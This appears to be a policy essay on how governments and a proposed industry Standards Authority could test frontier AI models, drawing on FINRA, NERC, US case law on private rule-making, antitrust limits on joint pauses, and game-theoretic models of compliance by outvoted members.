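The institutes' tests show that two honest laboratories could reach different verdicts on the same model, so governments might hesitate to accept each other's results. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's answers are, lowered one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. In the fraud and leakage tests, the institutes used two AI models to judge the agents' behaviour and compared their verdicts with those of human reviewers. One disagreed with the humans about 23 per cent of the time and the other about 28 per cent, and in most languages the AI judges were more lenient than the humans.

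Without mutual recognition, a developer might have to undergo tests by five governments, each free to ignore the others' results. Chemical regulation offers a partial solution. Under a 1981 OECD decision, members must accept each other's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice, but they may draw their own conclusions from the data.

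The five governments could likewise agree to accept measurements from any approved test centre that followed the annex, while each decided how much risk to allow in its own market. An outvoted member and the other members would then have to accept each other's measurements. Because a national test centre may be lenient with its own country's companies, the laboratory should repeat a random sample of tests. A centre whose results differed too much from the repeats would lose its approval.

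### Certifying countries and closing markets

A government that refuses access might reconsider if its companies lost customers abroad. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in its proposal for an International AI Organization. The organization would certify a country, rather than individual companies or models, if the country's oversight of AI met international standards. Its design borrows from the aviation and shipping agencies and from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

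The proposal would work in four steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards, mainly for dangers to public safety.
2. The organisation checks whether each country's laws and regulators apply them.
3. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They may also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.
4. After a transition period, the organisation may refuse to certify any country that does not impose these restrictions.

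Sanctions are often weak because each government would like others to bear the cost. The fourth step addresses this by putting a government's own certification at risk if it keeps trading freely with an uncertified country. Enforcement normally requires governments to act together, but here they would have to act together to avoid it.

The design also keeps foreign inspectors away from most company secrets, because each country's own regulator deals with its developers. Trager and colleagues see this as an advantage over an agency modelled on the IAEA. But the regulator belongs to a government that may have voted against the test. The organisation would have to check the regulator's work closely enough to notice if it was protecting a national champion, so foreign inspectors would again need some access to company secrets. Countries without the necessary expertise could ask the organisation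 to monitor their companies.

Suppose a developer in the fifth country earns 40 per cent of its revenue in the other four. The country's government would have to weigh that income, and perhaps the supply of chips, against the drawbacks of admitting testers. Companies in the same country that had cooperated fully would lose those markets too. They would have a strong reason to press their government to give way, but other members might hesitate to punish them.

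If certificates remain valid until a majority withdraws them, a country that is a large trading partner will probably never lose its certificate, because too many governments would fear the damage to their own economies. Having certificates expire every two years unless a majority renews them would require the country to win the votes, but a hostile majority could then withhold renewal over an unrelated quarrel. The agreement could limit this danger by requiring renewal whenever the arbitration panel found that the country met the published standards.

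Trager and colleagues expect the threat of exclusion to give every state a reason to join. The threat would have the least effect on a state with enough customers at home and its own supply of chips. The United States and China, where most frontier development takes place, come closest to this, although American companies rely heavily on chips made in Taiwan. The countries whose models most need testing may therefore be the hardest to pressure. They could also retaliate, as the United States threatened to do over shipping emissions.

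Import bans have other gaps. Customs officers cannot stop people from downloading a model whose weights are public, and using a model takes far less computing power than building one. It may also be hard to tell which goods were made with AI from an uncertified country. The proposal does not cover military and intelligence systems built under a state's direct authority, so a government could try to move a disputed project into that category. The bans would also have to comply with international trade law, which Trager and colleagues discuss in an appendix.

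None of the international AI bodies set up since 2023 certifies countries in this way, and some later work questions whether certification would be enough. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including an international standards body, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, a regulator could apply every agreed test correctly and still approve a dangerous model.

One draft proposal would control the chips used to train models instead of testing the models. It prohibits anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities, and lists challenge inspections among the ways to find hidden chips. This avoids having to judge whether a finished model is safe, but it requires much more access than a test does. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, until tamper-resistant monitoring could replace some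 of their visits.

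## Binding AI companies through an industry body

A government that loses a vote on testing can keep the laboratory's testers away from its companies. An industry body can avoid this problem by making the companies themselves members bound by its rules. American brokers and electricity companies already belong to such bodies, and three of the largest AI developers are planning one.

### The plan for a Standards Authority

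The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who gave up running Google's AI work in August 2026 but remains chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). In July, his *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for an American body to test frontier models, modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator. Industry would provide most of the funding. The body would set benchmarks, and any model that reached them would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public.

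At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers would have to pass them to deploy a model in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis told Axios that independent experts should hold most of the board seats (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

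Because the proposal ties the review to release, a developer could use an untested model internally for months, including to build the next one.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of an AI standards body, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

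*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. The White House told the companies to find industry consensus first, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The proposed Standards Authority would write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors and support outside testers. Its planners were still debating whether it should run tests itself.

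Some news aggregators have described the Authority as already launched. The better-sourced reports describe only a plan, and leave most of what an outvoted company would need to know undecided:

| | Hassabis's proposal | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | US government | None at first |
| Board | Mostly independent experts, with industry, government and open-source representatives | Names considered for chair and chief executive; no board announced |
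| Voting rule | Not specified | Not announced |
| Fees | Mostly from industry | Not announced |
| Who must take part | Every developer of a frontier-class model, once testing is compulsory | Undecided |
| If a model fails | No deployment in the United States, once testing is compulsory | Undecided |

On 29 September, six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed a separate White House accord that calls for internal controls, outside audits and regular meetings to set standards. It creates no new legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

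### The "cartel" objection

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, CNA reported, but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not answer him directly, but two days later he defended cooperation in general, saying the industry should coordinate to make sure it had enough time to work safely.

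Altman's defence explains why rivals might cooperate, but not why three of them should write the rules for the rest. Whoever sets the benchmarks also decides which competitors have to pay for testing. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round of assessments but could be included later. They could therefore be bound by standards they had no part in choosing.

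Cost is part of the same complaint. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, called the legislation proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones cannot (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). If compliance cost $5 million a year, a company earning $50 billion would spend 0.01 per cent of its revenue on it, while one earning $50 million would spend 10 per cent.

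Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would spare most small companies. A small developer that reached the frontier would still need a say in the rules and help with the cost.

### A contract can be left, a statute cannot

Suppose the Standards Authority opens with its three founders as members, and two of them vote for a new test that would delay the third's next model by six weeks. If the founding agreement is a contract that makes such votes binding, the third company must run the test or face a lawsuit from the others, though it can also resign. Companies that never joined, possibly including Meta, would not have to run the test.

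A contract can delay a company's exit by requiring a year's notice, and can keep the departing company bound for models it is already training. Financial remedies are less reliable because the other members would struggle to prove how much money they lost when a company skipped a test. American courts also generally refuse to enforce a fixed sum that works as a punishment instead of a reasonable estimate of the loss.

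Some private bodies keep their members because a member that left would lose something else it needs. The big payment card companies require shops to follow a common data security standard, and a shop that refuses can lose the ability to take cards. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The institute has no statutory power, but the operators' mutual insurer requires membership. Cloud providers, insurers or large customers could likewise require AI developers to hold the Authority's certificate. If they agreed among themselves to shut out developers without one, though, they might face an antitrust suit for a group boycott.

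Congress could bind companies without their consent by passing a statute that forbids any company to deploy a frontier model in the United States unless it belongs to the body and follows its rules. An outvoted company could then avoid the body's decision only by leaving the American market. FINRA and the electricity standards body both have this kind of statutory backing.

### FINRA: brokers must belong, and the regulator approves the rules

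Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a firm that trades securities with the American public generally has to join a registered association, and in practice that means FINRA. Expulsion therefore puts most firms out of business. FINRA's power over its members comes more from this threat than from the membership contract they sign.

The firms have little direct say over ordinary rules. FINRA's board adopts a rule and files it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator. The SEC publishes the proposal for comment and approves it only if it is consistent with the Act. The SEC can delete or rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative. Changes to members' fees can take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. The fees depend mainly on a firm's revenue, staff and trading.

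Public members must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. The firms elect seven governors: three from small firms, one from medium-sized firms and three from large ones. Members approved this arrangement in 2007, over the opposition of some, when the brokers' association that became FINRA put new by-laws to a vote as part of a merger. Small firms, which made up most of the membership, could no longer vote for every elected seat. Each member firm was to receive $35,000.

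A small firm called Standard Investment Chartered sued, arguing that the association had misled members about how much it could have paid them. The firm lost in 2011, when a federal appeals court held that the association was immune from damages claims over changes closely tied to its regulatory work. The association had this immunity because of the powers it exercised under federal law. A Standards Authority without government backing probably wouldn't have the same protection, so an outvoted company could sue it for damages.

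A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

### NERC: companies vote, and the regulator signs off

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the American power grid, including standards for cybersecurity. Unlike FINRA, it lets the industry vote on each one. NERC began as a voluntary organisation. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and two years later Congress provided for compulsory standards.

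For most of the time since then, a standard has gone through these steps:

1. A team of industry experts drafts it.
2. Companies and other interested parties vote in up to ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators, large consumers and regulators. Three quarters of those who registered for the ballot must respond.
3. The standard needs two thirds of the weighted vote.
4. NERC's independent board adopts it.
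5. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it or sends it back.

Once FERC approves it, the standard binds every company that owns, operates or uses the main grid, including those that voted no. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. Electricity suppliers pay NERC's costs roughly in proportion to the power their customers use, and FERC must approve the budget.

The weighting stops a large segment from swamping the others. Each segment with at least ten voters counts as one, divided according to how its members voted. A segment with fewer than ten counts for a tenth per voter. An AI body that counted this way might get the following result:

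| Segment | Voters | In favour | Weight of segment | Weighted votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Businesses that use the models | 60 | 54 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Cloud and chip companies | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Auditors and researchers | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Developers of open-weight models | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 94 | 71 (76%) | 4.4 | 2.6 (59%) |

Three quarters of the voters support the standard, but it fails because support outside the largest segment is too low. The founders would have to monitor which segments each company votes in. NERC allows a company to vote in every segment it qualifies for. Under the same rule, Google could vote in several, because it develops frontier models, designs chips and runs a cloud business.

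An industry ballot can also block a standard that the public needs. FERC cannot write a reliability standard itself, but it can order NERC to submit one on a particular subject. If a ballot fails while such an order is outstanding, NERC's board can use a special procedure to get past it. The board did this in 2024, after companies voted down drafts on how solar, wind and battery plants must behave during faults on the grid. An AI body would need a similar procedure, since companies would often be voting on tests that they might fail.

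### What the US Constitution allows

Congress cannot simply let a majority of AI companies bind the rest. It tried something similar for coal with the Bituminous Coal Conservation Act of 1935. Producers of more than two thirds of the country's coal could agree on maximum working hours with unions representing more than half the miners, and those hours then applied to the remaining producers. A similar agreement in each district could set minimum wages. All producers paid a 15 per cent tax on their coal, but those that joined the scheme got nine tenths of the tax back.

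The Supreme Court struck the Act down in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). It called the power over hours and wages "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because Congress had given it to private persons whose interests might conflict with those of their competitors. The size of the majority made no difference. An AI statute that let the three largest developers set binding tests for Cohere and Meta would have the same defect.

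Within four years, the Court had upheld two other laws that used industry votes. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Secretary of Agriculture could require inspection of tobacco at a market only if two thirds of the growers voting approved. The vote let growers block the government's rule but not write one. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court reasoned that the producers were helping the commission, which made the law.

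Courts have since disagreed about how much control the government must keep, and the most active dispute is over horseracing. In 2020 Congress let a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write national rules on doping and track safety, which took effect once the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approved them. The FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the statute, and could recommend changes but not make them. In 2022 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, held that this gave the private body final control over the rules. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC change the rules itself.

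| What the industry or private body could do | What the government could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fix hours and wages by majority (*Carter Coal*, 1936) | Nothing that mattered | Struck down |
| Approve or block an inspection rule (*Currin*, 1939) | Write the rule | Upheld |
| Propose minimum prices (*Sunshine*, 1940) | Approve, reject or change them | Upheld |
| Write horseracing rules (Fifth Circuit, 2022) | Approve or reject, but not change | Struck down |
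| Write horseracing rules after the amendment (Sixth Circuit, 2023; Fifth and Eighth Circuits, 2024) | Approve, reject or change | Rulemaking upheld, but the Supreme Court later set the judgments aside |

The appeals courts disagreed about enforcement even after the amendment. The Fifth Circuit objected in 2024 that the horseracing body could investigate and punish people before the FTC reviewed the case. The other two courts thought the FTC's later review and its power to write further rules were enough. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three judgments and told the courts to reconsider, so it would be risky for a drafter to rely on the more lenient view. Even NERC might be vulnerable to the Fifth Circuit's 2022 reasoning, because FERC can send a standard back but cannot rewrite it.

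FINRA had similar trouble when it tried to expel a broker, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure that would have put the firm out of business before the SEC could review the decision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that this gave a private body too much unsupervised power. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. The ruling was preliminary and did not affect the rest of FINRA's system. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025.

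For an AI body, the equivalent of expulsion is an order that keeps a model off the market. A few months' delay could use up most of a model's commercial life, so an agency should confirm the order before it takes effect. If the danger is too urgent to wait for confirmation, the agency should issue the order itself.

A further problem arises when the rule-maker competes with the companies it governs. In 2016 the same Washington court ruled that Congress could not let Amtrak, the passenger railway, help write performance standards that affected freight railways, because Amtrak shared tracks with them and had a commercial interest in the outcome. The Supreme Court had already held that Amtrak counted as part of the government, but that status did not remove the conflict of interest. A smaller rival could bring the same challenge against a board made up of frontier developers.

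### Making companies pay

The Supreme Court sent the horseracing judgments back to the lower courts because of *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about compulsory contributions. Telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private company run largely by people from groups with a stake in the fund estimates how much it needs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set the contribution rate.

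The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement six to three. It found that Congress had limited the charge by describing the services to support and requiring contributions "sufficient" for that purpose. The private company only advised the FCC, which could revise its figures and made the final decision. This suggests that Congress could require AI developers to pay for testing, if the statute said what the money was for and an agency set the rate.

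Free speech sets another limit. Farmers often vote on whether to tax themselves to promote their product, and those who lose the vote must pay too. United Foods, a mushroom grower, refused to pay for generic advertising because it wanted to tell customers that its own mushrooms were better. The Supreme Court ruled for the company in *United States v. United Foods* (2001) because the levy went mostly to advertising and was not part of a broader regulatory program, so the government was forcing a company to pay for speech it disagreed with.

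Four years later, in *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association*, the Court upheld a charge of one dollar per head of cattle that paid for the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner." Unlike the mushroom campaign, the beef campaign was the government's own speech, because the Secretary of Agriculture controlled its message. Cattle producers had approved their programme in a referendum, but that did not decide the case, since mushroom growers had also approved theirs in one.

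Fees that pay for testing AI models are safer than either levy, because running a test is not advertising. The risk begins when they also pay for lobbying or for a campaign telling the public that certified models are safe. A developer that thinks the tests are useless could object to funding that message. The body should pay for campaigns and lobbying from voluntary contributions.

Dividing the cost among companies raises fairness questions similar to those about governments' contributions. A charge based on revenue from frontier models, with an exemption for the first $100 million or so, would answer much of Sacks's complaint. It would also make the body depend on a few companies for funding, so those companies should have no power to reduce the budget for a test they expect to fail.

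### Antitrust limits on joint standards

A private body also has to avoid becoming the cartel that Gomez described. American courts usually judge joint product standards by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Standards can help buyers and make products safer, but they can also keep a rival's product off the market.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) was a dispute over the tubes that protect electrical wiring in buildings. Indian Head made plastic ones and asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve them in its model electrical code, which many states and cities adopt as law. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel tubes, and other steel interests recruited 230 new members, including a sales director's wife, to vote against the proposal at the association's annual meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

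A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. Allied Tube argued that its campaign was protected just as lobbying a legislature is. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the association was a private body whose members had commercial interests in the result. The Court did not object to companies voting on standards, but it expected a process fair enough to stop one side from buying the outcome.

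NERC's method of counting votes would have made the steel makers' tactic less effective, because a segment that adds 230 recruits still gets no more than one segment's weight. An AI body could also close its voting register some months before each ballot.

The body may also be liable. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers responsible when volunteers used its name to suggest that a competitor's safety device was dangerous. Congress later reduced the risk for standards organisations that follow open and balanced procedures. Those that notify the government can owe only actual damages instead of triple. The companies taking part don't get this protection.

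### An agreement to slow down

Coordinating a slowdown is legally much riskier than agreeing on a test. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to restrict output, which is normally illegal whatever the reason. Safety may not be an accepted excuse, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings.

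Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how the arrangement is designed. If each company decides alone whether to pause, the risk is low, but the arrangement has little effect because no company can rely on the others to stop. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. It still resembles a joint restraint, since one company's failed test would stop another company's work. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most risk, because the commitments, checks and penalties that would make it work would also be evidence of the agreement in court.

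AI companies already face a lawsuit over much less than a binding industry body. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis said they agreed. Six days later four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers do not object to each company slowing down by itself, but argue that an agreement to slow down together reduces the value of the services they pay for.

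The subscribers will have to prove that public statements of support amounted to an agreement. If a founding agreement let a majority of developers order a slowdown, the next plaintiff would already have that proof.

Amodei had expected the problem and used his essay to ask the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports this request, along with Altman's statement that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting. Altman is probably right that companies can share test methods without an exemption, but they may need one to agree to a pause.

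A promise by federal officials not to sue would give companies limited protection, because customers and state attorneys general can bring their own cases. Only legislation can protect companies from those cases. The Defense Production Act might help, because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and the Attorney General has cleared. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. However, the Act requires a threat to national defence or preparedness, and a court might not accept that a general slowdown in AI meets that requirement.

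Felstead opposes a general exemption from antitrust law for AI companies. He would welcome guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC on when a joint pause might be lawful. But he thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at defined thresholds, because a company that stops to obey the law is not conspiring with its rivals. Guidance would be quicker to produce and enough for most work on tests, but it would be a weak basis for a pause that cost each company billions of dollars.

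### What a drafter must secure

The strongest version of an AI industry body needs a statute, and in early December 2026 there wasn't one. Representative Lori Trahan published an updated FRONTIER Act in November, and California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, reported. A drafter working on such a statute would need it to do the following:

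- Require every company that develops a frontier model to join, including those that use the model only internally.
- Let the companies vote on standards in segments, but give a federal agency the power to approve, reject or rewrite the result, and to act if the companies fail to agree.
- Give people with no stake in any developer a majority on the board, and keep companies out of decisions about a competitor's model.
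- Have the agency review any order that keeps a model off the market before it takes effect.
- Define what the fees may pay for, and let the agency set the rate.
- Leave any order to slow down or pause to the agency.

The agency must also be able to do this work. The SEC spends about $2 billion a year. The federal centre that tests AI models gets $10 million, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its staff have been asked to report informally to the White House. If an agency that small approved whatever the industry sent it, the companies would in effect be governing their competitors, and an outvoted developer might persuade a court of this.

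Without a statute, the three companies can still bind themselves by contract on a narrower range of subjects. The central clause might read:

> Each member shall give an accredited tester access to every frontier model at least 30 days before release. The board, which has a majority of independent members, chooses the tests by a two-thirds vote, and its choice binds every member. Each member alone decides whether and when to release its model. A member may leave on twelve months' notice, but this clause continues to apply to any model it began training before it left.

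Even a shared 30-day wait affects when products reach the market, so the companies should ask the Justice Department for its view before they sign. Membership should be open to any developer on the same terms. The clause would require an outvoted member to take a test it opposed, but not to act on the result.

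## Getting an outvoted member to comply instead of refusing or leaving

A founding agreement can oblige an outvoted member to pay, change its rules or admit testers, but the member still decides whether to do so. A simple condition describes that choice. The member complies if

> c ≤ p + v·δ/(1−δ)

- **c** is the cost of obeying the decision, including the political cost at home.
- **p** is the penalty for refusing, such as interest, a fine or lost sales.
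- **v** is the net value of membership that the member would lose each year if it refused.
- **δ** (delta) is the weight the member gives next year against this one, between 0 and 1. At 0.8, a benefit of $10 million next year counts as $8 million today.

The last term adds up the losses from all future years. Next year's loss counts as δv today, the loss a year later as δ²v, and so on. If the total is S, multiplying it by δ gives the same series without its first item, so S − δS = δv, and S = v·δ/(1−δ).

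Suppose the laboratory's standard for guarding model weights would cost the outvoted government a one-time $40 million. The penalty for refusing is $5 million, and membership is worth $10 million a year.

| δ | Future years count as | Total cost of refusing | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 year of membership | $15 million | No |
| 0.7 | 2.3 years | $28 million | No |
| 0.8 | 4 years | $45 million | Yes |
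| 0.9 | 9 years | $95 million | Yes |

A government can refuse a decision that a more patient government with the same interests would carry out. Patience depends partly on how long ministers expect to stay in office and how long they expect the body to last.

The sum also includes every future year, but a government that expects the next two years to settle who leads in AI may ignore the years after that. At a δ of 0.8, it would count 1.44 years of membership instead of four, and the total cost of refusing would fall from $45 million to about $19 million.

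v should include only the benefits that the other members would really take away. If the government sees an even chance that they would let it stay after refusing, its expected future loss halves to $20 million and it refuses at a δ of 0.8 too. This is one reason the UN's retreat over arrears in 1965 mattered so much.

A yearly cost is harder to outweigh than a one-time cost. If obeying costs c every year and the penalty falls only once, the condition becomes c ≤ p(1−δ) + vδ. For the laboratory's budget increase of $6 million a year, with the same penalty and a δ of 0.8, membership must be worth at least $6.25 million a year before subtracting the increase.

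### When a voting rule can enforce itself

Maggi and Morelli (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, asked which voting rule works when nobody outside the body can enforce its decisions. In their model, members repeatedly decide whether to act together, and the action succeeds only if everyone takes part. Each member gains or loses from an action, and none knows in advance which side of future votes it will be on. If a member refuses to carry out a decision, cooperation ends for good.

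An outvoted member then complies only if it expects to gain at least as much from later actions as it loses from this one. This is the compliance condition with p set to zero and v as the average gain per decision. Unanimous decisions need no enforcement because no member has to act against its own interest.

The laboratory's five governments can illustrate the result. Assume that each action gains a supporter $5 million and costs an opponent $6 million, and that each government is equally likely to be either, independently of the others:

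| Votes needed | Average gain per member per decision | Smallest δ at which an outvoted member obeys |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | $0.78 million | 0.88 |
| 4 of 5 | $0.59 million | 0.91 |
| 5 of 5 | $0.16 million | None needed |

Raising the threshold from three votes to four means fewer members are outvoted, but those that are may be more likely to refuse to comply. An outvoted member still loses $6 million but has less to lose by ending cooperation, because the body passes fewer useful decisions. Maggi and Morelli therefore find that the best rule is either the most efficient majority or unanimity, not a threshold in between.

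In the model, majority rule lasts when governments are patient and stable, or when the body decides often. In the example, δ is the weight members give the next decision. If the laboratory votes once a year and its members give next year a weight of 0.8, majority rule fails. If it has enough business to vote every six months, δ rises to about 0.89, just enough to sustain decisions by three votes out of five.

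Outvoted members are also more likely to comply when members have similar preferences, because members that usually agree gain more from the body and so have more to lose by breaking it up. Low stakes help too, by reducing the temptation to refuse. Maggi and Morelli show that a body may do best with majority votes on technical questions and unanimity on sensitive ones, as the EU does. They also predict that a growing body may switch from unanimity to majority rule, but not back.

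The model is a poor guide to some AI decisions, because the laboratory's members can often tell who will lose a vote, and four of them could run many tests without the fifth. Maggi and Morelli consider the second case and find that a "coalition of the willing" may go ahead alone. They also acknowledge that members might prefer to renegotiate after a refusal instead of ending cooperation, which would make the threat of ending it much weaker.

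Macé and Treibich (2023), in *A Model of Repeated Collective Decisions*, found another reason why unanimity can work better than it looks, even when the majority can impose its decision. In their three-member example, some proposals give the members payoffs of 5, 1 and −3, and others give them 5, −1 and −1. Each member is equally likely to receive any of the three payoffs. Every proposal is worth passing because its total gains exceed its total losses.

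Under unanimity, members that voted only for their immediate interests would never pass anything, so they have a strong reason to support proposals that hurt them now. They will pass everything if δ is at least 0.75. Under majority rule, proposals of the first kind pass even when members vote only for their immediate interests. If these make up nine tenths of all proposals, members lose less if cooperation breaks down, and they pass everything only if δ is at least 0.91.

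### What a record of consensus can hide

Relying on consensus has drawbacks, even if unanimity is the only rule that enforces itself. The November 2026 model by van Elteren and Kleshnina shows some of them. In their model, a member can support a proposal, stand aside or veto it. An opponent stands aside if the immediate gain from a veto is no greater than the value of the future cooperation the opponent would lose, a comparison much like the compliance condition.

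Each member has a limit on how demanding a proposal it will let pass, and the group can't adopt anything more demanding than the lowest limit. If four of the laboratory's governments would accept a 30-day test and the fifth would accept only five days, the test lasts five days. The result would be the same if four governments would accept only five days and one would accept 30.

In 2022 every member of the Antarctic Treaty's environment committee except China supported special protection for the emperor penguin, and without China's agreement the committee could not recommend it. China still opposed special protection in 2025, but that year it co-proposed a revised plan for a single penguin colony, which passed.

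Van Elteren and Kleshnina also found that flexible bargaining can weaken the threat that keeps members in line. In a two-member version, members take turns making proposals that benefit the proposer and lower the other member's payoff by the same amount. Suppose a member loses 0.5 by vetoing and δ is 0.8. The members can sustain demands of up to 0.9 if a veto would end all meaningful cooperation. But after a veto, the next proposer would do better to demand up to 0.5, which the other member would accept. Both can foresee this, so neither takes the original threat seriously.

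Limiting what members can propose after a veto restores the threat of consequences for refusal. This is an argument for setting those consequences in the founding agreement, before members face an actual refusal that they might forgive.

The researchers also trained simple learning programs to play a related game. In one setting, proposals passed in 95 per cent of rounds, but only 0.3 per cent of the pairs had settled on rules that neither side could profit by breaking. Most of the chances to profit arose in situations that the programs rarely met. Governments are not learning programs, but a body whose members have never had a serious dispute should be cautious about treating its record as evidence of how they would behave in one.

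### Raising the cost of refusal and the value of staying

The threat of losing its voting rights deters a member only to the extent that its votes can change results. In a weighted system, the smallest payer may have too few votes to affect any decision, while the largest may know that the others depend on its money. Losing access to services can hurt a member more. The International Monetary Fund, for example, can first bar a member that breaks its obligations from borrowing. If the member persists, the Fund can suspend its voting rights with 70 per cent of the votes, and can later require it to leave if a majority of governors with 85 per cent of the votes agree. The Fund forced out Czechoslovakia in 1954 for withholding economic data.

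An AI body can use the same sequence, as long as it does not withhold warnings that protect everyone. The laboratory might first stop a refusing member from proposing tests, then stop recognising its test centres, and then suspend its vote. A missed deadline should trigger each step without a vote by the other members.

Trade restrictions can put pressure on a government that places little value on votes or services. The Montreal Protocol bans trade in controlled substances with countries outside the treaty. It also gave developing countries about ten extra years to comply and a fund that pays their added costs, which has approved more than $4 billion. Together, these measures made joining less costly than staying out, though their separate effects are difficult to distinguish.

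Forethought combines similar incentives in its proposal for an international project to develop AGI. Countries that agree not to train frontier models without permission would be "in good standing", even if they did not join. They could trade in AI products, use some of the project's models and share a tenth of its equity, with half of that share divided equally among countries and half by population. Countries not in good standing would be cut off from AI-related trade.

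If the project made $100 billion a year in profit, paid it all out and had 100 countries in good standing, a country with 1 per cent of their combined population would receive $100 million a year. That would be a large v for a small country. But the ban on training would apply at once, while the profits might come years later. The offer therefore appeals mainly to governments that are willing to wait and to those that could not build a frontier model anyway.

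Side payments can make up the difference when an outvoted member would lose less in penalties and membership benefits by refusing than it would spend on complying. In the security standard example, a government with a δ of 0.7 would spend $40 million to comply and lose about $28 million by refusing. The four supporters could cover the difference by paying about $3 million each.

Maggi and Morelli point out that the money must arrive after the member complies. If it arrives earlier, the member can keep it and refuse anyway. But the supporters may be tempted not to pay once they have what they want. They could solve both problems by depositing the money with the laboratory before the work begins.

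Compensation also gives governments that want the standard a reason to vote no, because they might hope to be paid for accepting it. The laboratory should therefore base payments on audited costs, not on how members voted.

Phase-ins do less to secure compliance than they appear to. At a δ of 0.7, a $40 million cost due in three years counts as less than $14 million today. The government will readily agree to it now, but when payment is due it will face the full $40 million, with the same penalty and the same value of membership. A delay helps if it lowers the real cost, for instance by letting companies replace equipment when it wears out. Otherwise the schedule needs early steps that are expensive to undo.

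### Letting chips enforce the rules

The AI chips that Aarne and Petrie describe could make some refusals technically impossible instead of just expensive. Each chip would carry a set of rules, such as a ban on training models above a certain size without safety checks. The chip would accept new rules only if enough members had signed them cryptographically. Under a "k of n" system, an update would need k of the n votes, which could be weighted.

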